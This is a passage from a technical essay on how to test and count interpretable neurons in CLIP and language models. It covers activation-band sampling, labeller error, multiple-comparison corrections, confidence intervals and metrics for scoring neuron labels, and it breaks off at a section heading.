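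*Curve Detectors* reweights the plot for a curve neuron that fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. With the real frequencies restored, the neuron's strong activations became too rare to see on the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves were ones on which it fired weakly or not at all. The paper attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. It also questions whether weak firing should count as much as strong firing, and proposes weighting each band by its average activation as well as its number of images. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. In the invented example, the same weighting raises the concept's share from 8% to 17%.

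If we count images, we learn what we would probably find by picking at random an image that makes the neuron fire. Weighting each image by its activation gives a rough idea of what contributes most to the neuron's output, assuming that an activation twice as large has about twice the influence.

In principle, the same counts could also give P(firing | concept), by dividing the estimated number of firing images that show the concept by the estimated number that show it across all bands, including those where the unit doesn't fire. In practice, this estimate can be far off. For the same ten million images, the true figure is 18%. Suppose someone labels all 200 firing images but only 100 of the rest, making no mistakes. If none of the 100 shows X, the estimate is 100%. If one does, it stands for about 100,000 images and the estimate drops to 0.2%. Even labelling every image would give a poor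 estimate if the labeller wrongly saw X in one out of every 10,000, since that would add about 1,000 false cases to the 820 real ones among the non-firing images. The curve study left out this kind of estimate for much the same reason.

A more efficient approach is to look for the informative images deliberately and correct for having done so. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use importance sampling, which rests on the identity

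$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

The left side is the average of a quantity *h* over images drawn with their ordinary probabilities *p*. The right side is the same average computed from images drawn with other probabilities *q*, with more weight given to images that are less likely under *q* than under *p*. Drawing equally from each band is a special case in which an image's weight is proportional to the size of its band.

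The team chose *q* using both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's guess about whether the image shows the concept. Images with only high activation or only the concept, such as a lizard photo that doesn't activate a supposed lizard neuron, are then sampled more often than images with neither. SigLIP's mistakes should mainly make the estimate noisier, because every image still has some chance of being selected. In tests on an ImageNet classifier, not CLIP, the method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a similar accuracy. The team estimated the correlation between activation and concept, but the same weights work for either conditional share.

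### What depends on the labeller

According to the credits of the CLIP paper, Cammarata made all three plots, labelling more than 1,500 images. He couldn't see the activations, so he couldn't adjust a category to fit a number, but he could still know which neuron he was studying and guess that a picture of Trump came from near the top of its range. This hardly matters for a clear portrait, but it could affect whether he labelled a borderline picture, such as a crowd in red caps, as "related to Trump".

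The choice of categories is a bigger concern, because the labeller picked them after looking at the images and with a hypothesis in mind. An unexpected theme could easily end up among the leftovers, and the categories may fit that sample better than a new one. It would be safer to choose the categories using half the images, write down their definitions, and have people who don't know the hypothesis label the other half. Mixing in images sampled for other neurons would make it harder for them to guess what the experiment was about.

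The curve study shows how hard labelling can be. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether some faint curves were real. He and his coauthors then visualized what excited the neuron in each image, and found subtle curves in many images that he had not counted as curves. They concluded that the neuron was better than a person at spotting them. That may be true, but correcting labels only where they disagree with the neuron can only raise its measured accuracy. A fair review would apply the same scrutiny to the images he had called curves.

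Using several labellers helps, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid online workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose that 1% of images show a concept and that workers err independently at this rate. If one worker says an image shows the concept, the probability that it does is only 6%. If two workers both say so, the probability is 31%, and if three do, it is 75%. So for rare concepts, most of a single labeller's positive answers could be wrong even if the labeller isn't especially careless.

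The share measured in a band is also less certain when the band holds few images. If 27 of a band's 30 images show Trump, the observed share is 90%, but the true share could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%. Researchers without millions of images may not be able to fill the top bands. They could widen those bands, as long as they report each band's width and number of images.

### Later work on the whole range

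Later studies have automated parts of this method, mostly on image classifiers. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the activations of neurons in a ResNet-50 into eight equal bands and used ImageNet's class labels in place of a human labeller. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dogs lower down. Methods that relied on its top images missed the dogs. However, ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so even a random handful of its images will include some. A band shows that a neuron responds to dogs only if their share of the band is well above their share of the whole dataset.

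La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead used an algorithm to divide each neuron's activations into clusters and find a label for each cluster. The labels can combine concepts, as in "sky or blue". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which develops the same method, reports that some clusters received much the same labels for most neurons, usually colours and backgrounds. We learn little about an individual neuron from a label that fits nearly every neuron's weak activations.

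Weak activations can still matter. The 2024 work also found that masking lower ranges changed a classifier's predictions about as much as masking the highest range. Oikarinen and Weng set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero and measured how the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Images in the top 0.2% therefore had about seven times the average effect per image, but most of the total effect came from images outside the top 10%.

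This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that the language model Qwen does almost as well without its weakest activations, because the two studies measured different things. The Qwen study compared the damage from removing weak activations with the whole model's loss, while Oikarinen and Weng compared the effect of each part of a neuron's range with the neuron's total effect, which may be small. We can't tell from either result how much CLIP relies on weak activations.

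A typical sparse autoencoder feature is zero for most images and never negative, so its plot should have a separate band for zeros. Sampling the rest of the range can still change the feature's label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a text-only model that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, while examples from the middle of its range include text about troops, an attack and a threat from Pakistan.

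In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for contrastive image-text models, using SAE features in SigLIP 2. They showed GPT-5.6-Terra example images for a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more, so chance accuracy was 50%. When the examples were only top-activating images, accuracy was 61.0% on a dataset of North American birds and 71.8% on ImageNet. Adding images with low activations raised these to 67.9% and 73.5%. The gain may have been larger for birds because differences between species are easier to miss without a contrasting example. The experiment didn't sample the middle of the range, so it can't show whether a feature responds to something different there, as the East Africa neuron does.

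Some recent studies of CLIP still use only the images that activate a unit most. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) looks for neurons that favour particular shapes or colours by counting how often each shape or colour appears among a neuron's top images from a set of 500 artificial pictures. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) classifies tens of thousands of SAE features by whether they respond to local details or to the wider scene. For each feature, it takes the five images that activate the feature most, shifts the crop of each slightly, and measures how far the activation moves relative to the picture's content. A feature that tracks a local detail in those five images might depend more on the wider scene when it fires weakly. Repeating the measurement on five images from each of several activation bands would show whether the classification holds across the feature's range.

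## How many units support a claim about the whole model?

Studying one neuron across its whole range of activations takes so much labelling that Goh and colleagues did it for only three of the 2,560 neurons in the layer they examined. Three well-tested neurons are enough to show that such neurons exist, but not how common they are, because the team picked them for being interesting.

One neuron that passes thorough tests can establish an existence claim such as "CLIP has a neuron for Australia." A claim about frequency, such as "Most of CLIP's neurons are interpretable," needs a random sample. The researcher numbers every unit in the layer, has a computer pick some at random, and reports on all of those picked, including the uninteresting ones. Publishing the random seed lets other people check that the researcher didn't replace any sampled neurons with more interpretable ones.

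A random sample is a poor way to show that something doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher samples 50 of a layer's 2,560 neurons and none responds to a particular city. If a share *p* of the layer's neurons did respond to it, the sample would miss them all with probability (1 − *p*)^50, which is 5% when *p* is 5.8%. So the layer could easily contain a hundred such neurons, and showing that it has none requires searching all 2,560.

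### What a large search finds by luck

Searching a whole layer creates a different problem. Suppose a computer compares each of 2,560 neurons with each of 20,000 words and gives every pair a score for how well they match. A pair counts as a match if its score is so high that an unrelated pair would reach it only one time in a million. This sounds strict, but there are 51.2 million pairs:

$$2{,}560 \times 20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 51.2$$

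Even if no neuron were related to any word, we should expect about 51 matches by chance, and the best dozen would look impressive in a figure. This is the *multiple comparisons* problem. The pairs aren't independent, which doesn't change the expected number of matches but does make chance matches tend to cluster. A neuron that matches "puppy" by chance will probably match "dog" and "kennel" too, which makes the result look more convincing than it is.

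A person can also do this search by eye. Someone who looks at a grid of top images and thinks of a word that fits is choosing from their whole vocabulary. If they do this for every neuron in the layer, they make tens of millions of comparisons without recording them.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false match below 5%, each pair would have to have a p-value below 0.05 / 51.2 million, or about one in a billion.

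Such small probabilities are easy to get wrong. On a normal curve, a value six standard deviations above the average has a probability of about one in a billion. But CLIP's activations have much thicker tails. If they fall off exponentially on both sides, the probability is about one in 10,000. If the score is a neuron's activation on a picture of the word, a typical neuron would then pass six standard deviations for about two of the 20,000 words, whatever it responds to.

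Shuffling the data avoids assuming a distribution for chance matches. The experimenter keeps all the neurons' activations for each image together, and all of its labels together, but pairs the two sets at random. After each shuffle, a computer finds the best match among all 51.2 million neuron-label pairs. A real match counts only if it beats the best shuffled match in at least 950 of 1,000 shuffles. The test also accounts for related labels, because they stay related in the shuffled data.

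The 2005 study of neurons in epilepsy patients used a simpler form of shuffling, comparing each neuron's score with its scores for 99 random groups of pictures. A neuron should pass that test by luck about one time in a hundred, so one or two of the 132 responsive units should have passed by luck, but 51 passed.

A researcher labeling a whole layer may accept a few wrong labels, and can compare the number of matches with the number expected by luck. If luck alone would produce about 51 matches at the one-in-a-million threshold and 1,051 pairs pass, about 5% of those are probably false. If only 60 pass, most are probably false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses this comparison to find the loosest threshold that keeps the expected share of false matches below a chosen limit.

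Often the simplest remedy is to pick the best word for each neuron using one set of images, then test only those pairs on new images. This reduces the number of comparisons from 51.2 million to 2,560, so the corrected significance threshold is about one in 51,000. If only ten neurons are tested, and they are chosen before anyone looks at the new images, the threshold is one in 200.

These corrections work only if the researcher knows how many comparisons there were. Someone who tried three layers, four models and two wordings of each label made 24 times as many as someone who tried one of each, even if the paper describes only the combination that worked. It is therefore best to write down the neurons, words, images and threshold in advance. If the dataset is very large, even a neuron's faint tendency to respond to dogs can pass a strict threshold, so the paper should also report the effect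 size.

### Fifty neurons from CLIP

Goh and colleagues' best evidence about how common interpretable neurons are is a sample of 50 neurons, reported in a footnote. They classified 38 (76%) as interpretable, nine (18%) as polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and three (6%) as yet uninterpretable.

They give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the first figure. If we take many random samples of *n* neurons from a layer where a share *p* is interpretable, the share in the samples will vary with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

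$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{50}}\approx 0.060$$

We don't know the true *p*, so the calculation uses the observed 76%. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, and 1.96 × 0.060 is about 0.12. The interval is therefore 76% plus or minus 12 points. To get a margin of *m*, we solve the same formula for *n*:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{3.84\times 0.76\times 0.24}{0.05^2}\approx 280$$

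So a margin of five points would require about 280 neurons. If they all came from a single layer of 2,560, about 250 would be enough, because the sample would cover about a tenth of the layer.

The whole interval is above 50%, so if the sample was random and the judgements were sound, it supports the statement in OpenAI's announcement of the work that the majority of the neurons are readily interpretable. The sample gives a much less precise estimate of how many neurons are uninterpretable. For three out of 50, the simple formula gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives 2% to 16%. In a layer of 2,560, that could mean anywhere from about 50 to about 400 uninterpretable neurons.

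### Who judged, and by what rule?

The interval accounts only for random variation in which neurons were sampled. The footnote doesn't specify whether the team picked them at random, who classified them, or what made a neuron "interpretable", and the paper's credits don't list anyone for this count.

The percentage depends heavily on the rule. Someone who accepts neurons with several clear meanings could combine the first two groups and report 94% from the same 50 neurons, while requiring one meaning throughout a neuron's range might give much less than 76%. The team's preliminary analysis of the layer relied on feature visualizations, top images and top words, which all show only the top of a neuron's range. They would give little hint of the East Africa neuron's response to ethnicity.

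Judges also make mistakes, and more neurons won't correct a consistent one. If judges call a share *s* of the truly interpretable neurons interpretable, and also a share *f* of the others, then

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-f}{s-f}$$

If *s* is 95% and *f* is 40%, an observed 76% would mean a true share of 65%. These rates are invented, but *f* could well be high, since people are good at finding themes. One could estimate *f* by mixing in units that should be meaningless, such as random directions, without telling the judges which they are.

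It also helps to have two people judge every neuron separately and to report how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can overstate how reliable their judgments are, because two judges who each call 76% of neurons interpretable, but choose which ones at random, would agree 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²).

### How many region neurons does CLIP have?

A looser definition can more than triple a count. CLIP has many *region neurons*, which respond to places. To estimate how many, Goh and colleagues listed the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the matching adjectives and words for inhabitants, and currencies. They then found the five words that most activated each neuron when shown as images. In RN50x4, all five were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. In other CLIP models the share was between 2% and 4%.

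This rule is clear and repeatable, but it misses neurons whose words only imply a place. The paper's examples are "hockey" for a Canada neuron, "volkswagen" for a German one and "palm" for an equatorial one. To allow for these, the team grouped neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated what share of each group was really regional. They estimated that about 4% of neurons (roughly 100) were regional under a fairly conservative definition, and up to 8% (about 200) under a more liberal one.

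The strict test covered every neuron in the layer, but the two larger figures are estimates, so estimation error could account for some of the difference between 64 and 200. The gap between 4% and 8% comes mainly from decisions about borderline cases, such as whether to count a polysemantic neuron if one of its meanings is a place, an entrepreneurship neuron that also responds to California, or a cold neuron that responds to the Arctic. The paper calls neurons like the last two "secondarily regional". It also warns that a neuron may respond weakly to part of a map for no good reason, and suggests checking that the neuron responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of places there.

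The estimate is also sensitive to the largest group. Suppose 2,200 neurons have no geographic word among their top five. If 1% of them are regional, that adds 22 neurons to the total. If 3% are, it adds 66, which is more than the strict test found altogether. Judging a random 50 of them wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish 1% from 3%.

The definition also affects conclusions about bias. Goh and colleagues say the model seems to dedicate about 4% of its regional neurons to Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. They describe neurons for three African regions, which would be 4.7% of 64 regional neurons but 1.5% of 200, although a looser definition might also add African neurons. Africa looks underrepresented either way, but comparing two models would mean little unless both counts used the same rule. Goh and colleagues also caution against concluding that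 CLIP fails to represent individual African countries, since it can represent them with combinations of neurons.

### The 2026 recounts in language models

In 2026, researchers argued over how many neurons in language models people can understand. Their dispute shows how much a count can change when the criterion changes, though the percentages for these text models don't carry over to CLIP.

The low figures come from a 2023 project described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, meaning that GPT-4 judged them to account for most of what the neuron did when most active. Cammarata, who started the project, says it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both figures partly reflect GPT-4's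 ability at the time. Its explanations were worse than those people wrote, and scores rose when it revised them after considering possible counterexamples.

Cammarata has since returned to the same model, GPT-2 XL, with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The 95% interval is about 66% to 74%, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 1.7%. The neurons haven't changed since 2023, but the tools and the question have. The 1.7% figure is the share of neurons whose automatic explanations scored well, while the 70% figure is the share he thinks have one main meaning. A neuron with a single subtle meaning could easily count towards the second figure but not the first.

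Scoring both the old and the new explanations of the 500 neurons by both criteria would show how much each change contributed. If the new explanations also do far better by the 2023 scoring, better tools explain much of the rise. Otherwise, the looser question explains most of it.

The most quoted figure is higher still. It comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range, and each side is counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that comparing 1.7% with 90% is not "apples-to-apples". The objection is right, because the two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, and they count different things.

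The percentage of units with one job depends on whether you count poles or neurons. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons (0.9²) have one job at each pole, and some of those will have a different job at each. The distinction hardly arises for CLIP's ResNets, because the ReLU turns negative activations into zero.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough, since it depends on how weak an activation one is willing to include and on what one counts as one thing. He says he included a figure because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures at strong activations, but he notes that these samples were small. "Not an arbitrary mixture" is also an easier test to pass than "one main job".

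He gives an example of how a poor tool can lower the count. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have some unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. This kind of correction is reasonable, but it should apply equally to neurons that already seem to have a single meaning. If researchers re-examine only the neurons that seem to have several, the count can only go up. Neel Nanda's objection, reported by IBTimes UK, that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely is about the same choice of criterion.

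In the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues use a criterion that depends less on whether texts look alike. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its activity into "modes" by the role it plays. They report that more than half of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one mode, or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the others.

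In their Anthropic study of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron could contribute "cheese" in one sentence and "parliament" in the next without ever contributing both at once, so the share of neurons with a single meaning could be much lower than 99%.

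### From one model to others

Findings from one model may not hold for another, however many neurons a researcher samples. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. A count of interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets therefore gives little idea of what to expect in a vision transformer.

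Tigges and colleagues found that a language model does almost as well with only the strongest 7.8% of its neuron activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) looks for the same pattern in 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Either trend could support a general claim about large models. The post also reports that the original 7.8% leaves out a group of neurons that are always in use, and that including them raises the figure to about 18%. It doesn't test the 90% figure for single-job neurons, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

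Goh and colleagues compared neurons across four CLIP models. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some seemed to have no neuron for the United Kingdom. Some models had several neurons for Africa, and others had one.

The authors think chance plays a large part in which neurons form. People also seem more likely to get a neuron if they are common in the training data and provoke strong reactions. The data dates from 2019, and the authors suspect that 2016 data would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Frequency doesn't seem to fully explain which regions get neurons. They guess that a place is less likely to get its own neuron reliably if it fits into a larger group. When there is no UK neuron, a Europe neuron seems to cover the country, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent.

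Four models is a small sample. If only half of all models trained this way developed a Trump neuron, all four would still have one about 6% of the time. The four are also closely related, since they come from the same company and period. Finding a Trump neuron in all of them is weak evidence about SigLIP 2, which Google trained on different data.

Looking for the same neuron in several models raises the multiple comparisons problem again. Two layers of 2,560 neurons each contain about 6.6 million possible pairs, so every neuron in one model will have a closest counterpart in the other, even if the match is poor. It would be better to define an Australia neuron beforehand, perhaps as one that responds strongly to the country's name, to photographs of its landmarks and to its outline on an unlabelled map, and then count how many models have one. The same approach could test the guess about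 larger groups. One could list in advance some countries that fit easily into a larger region, such as Belgium, and some that don't, such as New Zealand, matching the two lists for how often the countries appear in captions. If the guess is right, countries on the second list should have their own neurons in more of the models.

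## Does a label predict the unit's activity on new images?

If "Australia" is a good label for a neuron, someone who knows only the label should be able to pick out which new images will make the neuron fire. To test this, a researcher could show people a few thousand new images, ask which ones show Australia, and compare their answers with the neuron's activations. If the two don't match, the label might be too broad (many pictures of Australia leave the neuron inactive), too narrow (the neuron also fires for New Zealand), or wrong altogether.

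### Three sets of images for one neuron

A label nearly always fits the images that suggested it. Suppose a neuron fires on five of 100 images at random, and a computer searches for its best label among 20,000 words, each of which applies to a random 5% of images. About 23 of those words will apply to at least three of the five firing images, so the computer can report a label with a P(concept | firing) of at least 60%. On new images the figure would be about 5%, because the word and the neuron's firing are unrelated.

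The remedy is to use different images for finding the unit, choosing its label and scoring the label. With a million images, a researcher studying one neuron in CLIP's RN50x4 could divide them like this:

1. **Discovery (600,000 images).** Find the neuron, look at images from its whole activation range, and write down candidate labels, such as "Australia", "kangaroos" and "beaches".
2. **Selection (200,000 images).** Choose one label and set the firing threshold. Write down what counts as showing the concept, including awkward cases such as a koala in a German zoo.
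3. **Scoring (200,000 images).** Have people who can't see the activations mark which images show the concept, then calculate the scores.

Each set of scoring images can be used for only one test. If the researcher changes the label to "Australian wildlife" after a disappointing score, the new label needs to be tested on new images, because the results on the old ones influenced the choice.

A random division can also leak information between the discovery and scoring sets. Collections from the web contain resized copies, frames from the same video and dozens of photographs of the same event. If related images end up in both sets, those in the scoring set aren't really new. It is safer to group related images first and put each group into a single set.

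Oikarinen and Weng used a split of this kind for their image classifiers. They used 70% of the images to choose the concepts and their weights, 10% for tuning, and 20% for scoring. For ImageNet, the scoring set contained 10,000 unseen images.

### Images from a different source

All three sets still come from one collection. If most of its pictures of Australia are sunny travel photographs, a neuron that responds to blue skies over beaches could do well on the scoring set. A further test should use images from a different source and keep the label and threshold the same. A label that fits one dataset may not fit another, as with the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed between datasets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests that this change could also have arisen because the researchers looked only at the sentences that activated each neuron most.

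*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) describes a test of labels for 64 neurons in an image classifier, not CLIP, using images from a second source. For each label, such as "snowy mountain" or "crosswalk", the researchers retrieved up to 100 images from Google Images. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images they tested made the neuron fire. They also found that these images activated the neuron significantly more than images retrieved for other labels. This is a useful test of P(firing | concept), but a neuron that fires for almost any outdoor scene could pass it with the label "snowy mountain".

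P(concept | firing) depends on how common the concept is, so it can differ between two image collections even if the neuron behaves identically in both. Suppose the neuron fires on 80% of images that show the concept and 1% of those that don't. P(concept | firing) is 45% if the concept appears in 1% of a collection, and 90% if it appears in 10%. To test whether the neuron's behaviour has changed, one should compare its firing rate on images with the concept between the two collections, and do the same for images without it.

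### Turning the comparison into a score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that 19 earlier studies that look very different all compare two lists of numbers. The *activation vector* **a** gives the unit's activation on each image. The *concept vector* **c** has a 1 for each image that shows the concept and a 0 for each image that doesn't, or a number in between if people disagree. The studies differ in where the concept vector comes from, whether its entries describe whole images or smaller pieces, which images they use, and how they score the match.

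Several scores need to know only whether the unit fired. Let $b_i$ be 1 if it fired on image *i* and 0 otherwise. The two conditional shares are then

$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{firing})=\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad P(\text{firing}\mid\text{concept})=\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

*Intersection over union* (IoU) takes the images that both make the unit fire and show the concept, and divides their number by the number of images that do at least one of these:

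$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i+\sum_i c_i-\sum_i b_i c_i}$$

*Correlation* uses the activations themselves, so it doesn't need a threshold:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here *n* is the number of images, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each vector. The result is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated label.

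The paper illustrates the scores with a unit that fires only for pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit fires on the first three.

| Label | P(concept \| firing) | P(firing \| concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P(concept | firing) is the same for "pet" and "animal", and P(firing | concept) is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so neither measure is enough to pick the best label. IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet". Correlation is 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat". It is undefined for "animal", which applies to every image and so gives no information about which ones will make the unit fire.

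### Deleting and doubling the labels

A good score should fall when a label gets worse. The team tested 18 scores by starting with the best available label for a unit and damaging its concept vector in one of two ways:

- **Missing labels.** Change each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets unit.
- **Extra labels.** Change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal".

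They then counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both checks, on average across several models. It also had to pass on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows some of the results for real units.

| Score | Fell with labels missing | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
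| P(concept \| firing), as when judging top images | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| P(firing \| concept) | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

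Only the last five passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two conditional shares, precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as recall rises.

The 0% result matters most for research on CLIP, because people so often judge a label by whether it fits a unit's top images. Adding labels at random can raise the number of those images that count as showing the concept but never lower it, so the score can't fall. Having more people judge the top images, or judge them more carefully, therefore can't reveal that a label is too broad.

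P(firing | concept) has the opposite weakness, because deleting labels at random raises this score about as often as it lowers it. If a unit fires on 80% of pet pictures, it will also fire on about 80% of a random half of them.

A real label that is too narrow leaves out whole categories of images, as "dog" leaves out all the cats, rather than random images. The team therefore repeated the checks on an ImageNet classifier using real narrower and broader categories. Nearly all the scores had the same pass or fail results as they did with random changes.

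Some recent methods test a label on generated images and share a weakness with P(firing | concept), which is that they can miss that a label is too narrow. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images from a label and measures the share that make the unit fire. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares activations on generated images with activations on ordinary ones, some of which may also show the concept. Either method could rate "dog" about as highly as "pet" for the pets unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also uses generated images, but adds a correlation on real held-out images, which should reveal that the unit also fires for cats.

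### Top-and-random sampling

Researchers often save labelling effort by scoring a label on a mixture of top images and random ones. The random images are supposed to reveal when a label is too broad. In the experiments above, the mixture contained 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 random images. With this mixture, the share of units for which extra labels lowered the correlation fell from 99.9% to 60.3%.

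The random half fails because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, doubling its labels adds a wrong label to about one image in 1,000. The chance that any of the 25 random images has a wrong label is only about 2.5%. Otherwise, the sample contains no evidence that the label has become too broad.

Even the 60.3% average is inflated by two of its eight experiments, which scored 93% and 94%. Those two used bird photographs and attributes that each appeared in at least 5% of the images. The other six scored between 45% and 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The importance sampling that Oikarinen and colleagues use avoids this bias.

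This problem had already affected the well-known labels from OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2, which scored each label on five top examples and five random ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 neurons chosen at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that made each neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label.

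Neurons fired 64% of the time when the labeled concept was present, and the concept was present 50% of the time when they fired, for an F1 of 0.56. A neuron labeled "color-related words", for example, fired for violet and pink but not for magenta. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the original labels did contain information, but they were far less accurate than their original scores implied.

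Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how a wrong label can pass a test on random examples. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The label looks perfect unless one of the test's five random examples contains "2001", which is very unlikely. The solution is to look for examples of "2001" deliberately, just as one would start with pictures of the concept when testing a CLIP neuron.

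Rare concepts can also make a score useless when the researcher labels every image. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1,000 images in a million that show a concept, but the researcher marks those images and 1,000 others as showing it. Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because they still agree on the 998,000 images that are unmarked and don't activate the unit. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation from 1 to 0.71. If the concept appeared in 100,000 images, marking twice as many would lower accuracy to 90%, and the mistake would be obvious.

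AUC has much the same problem. It is the chance that a random image that makes the unit fire fits the label better than a random one that doesn't, counting ties as half. Almost all the non-firing images are easy cases, so a thousand mistakes among them barely lower the AUC. This especially affects SAE features, which rarely fire.

### Units whose function is known

We can also compare scores by testing them on units whose correct label we know. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class, so the "goldfish" neuron should have the label "goldfish". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* scored every pairing of neurons and labels, and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the others. On this measure, 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0.

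Correlation had the highest average, 0.88 over ten experiments. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Judging by top images averaged 0.67, and correlation on a mixture of top and random images averaged 0.66.

The average for top images combines two very different results. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the possible labels, judging by top images scored 0.999. When the team added units and labels for about 400 broader categories, that score fell to 0.08, while the score for correlation fell only to 0.94. Top images are good evidence for a label when all the alternatives are equally specific, but very poor evidence when the list includes both a broad category, such as "dog", and a narrower one within it, such as "beagle".

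Cosine similarity did well, but it has a flaw that neither check revealed. It is the same as correlation except that it doesn't subtract the averages. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier made cosine similarity lose nearly all its ability to match units with labels, even though the added constant carries no information about the images. The other scores didn't change. This illustrates why the paper treats passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

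A metric passes this test based on its average result across neurons, so it can still fail for many individual neurons. In the last layer of a scene-classification network, deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons.

### Was CLIP among the models?

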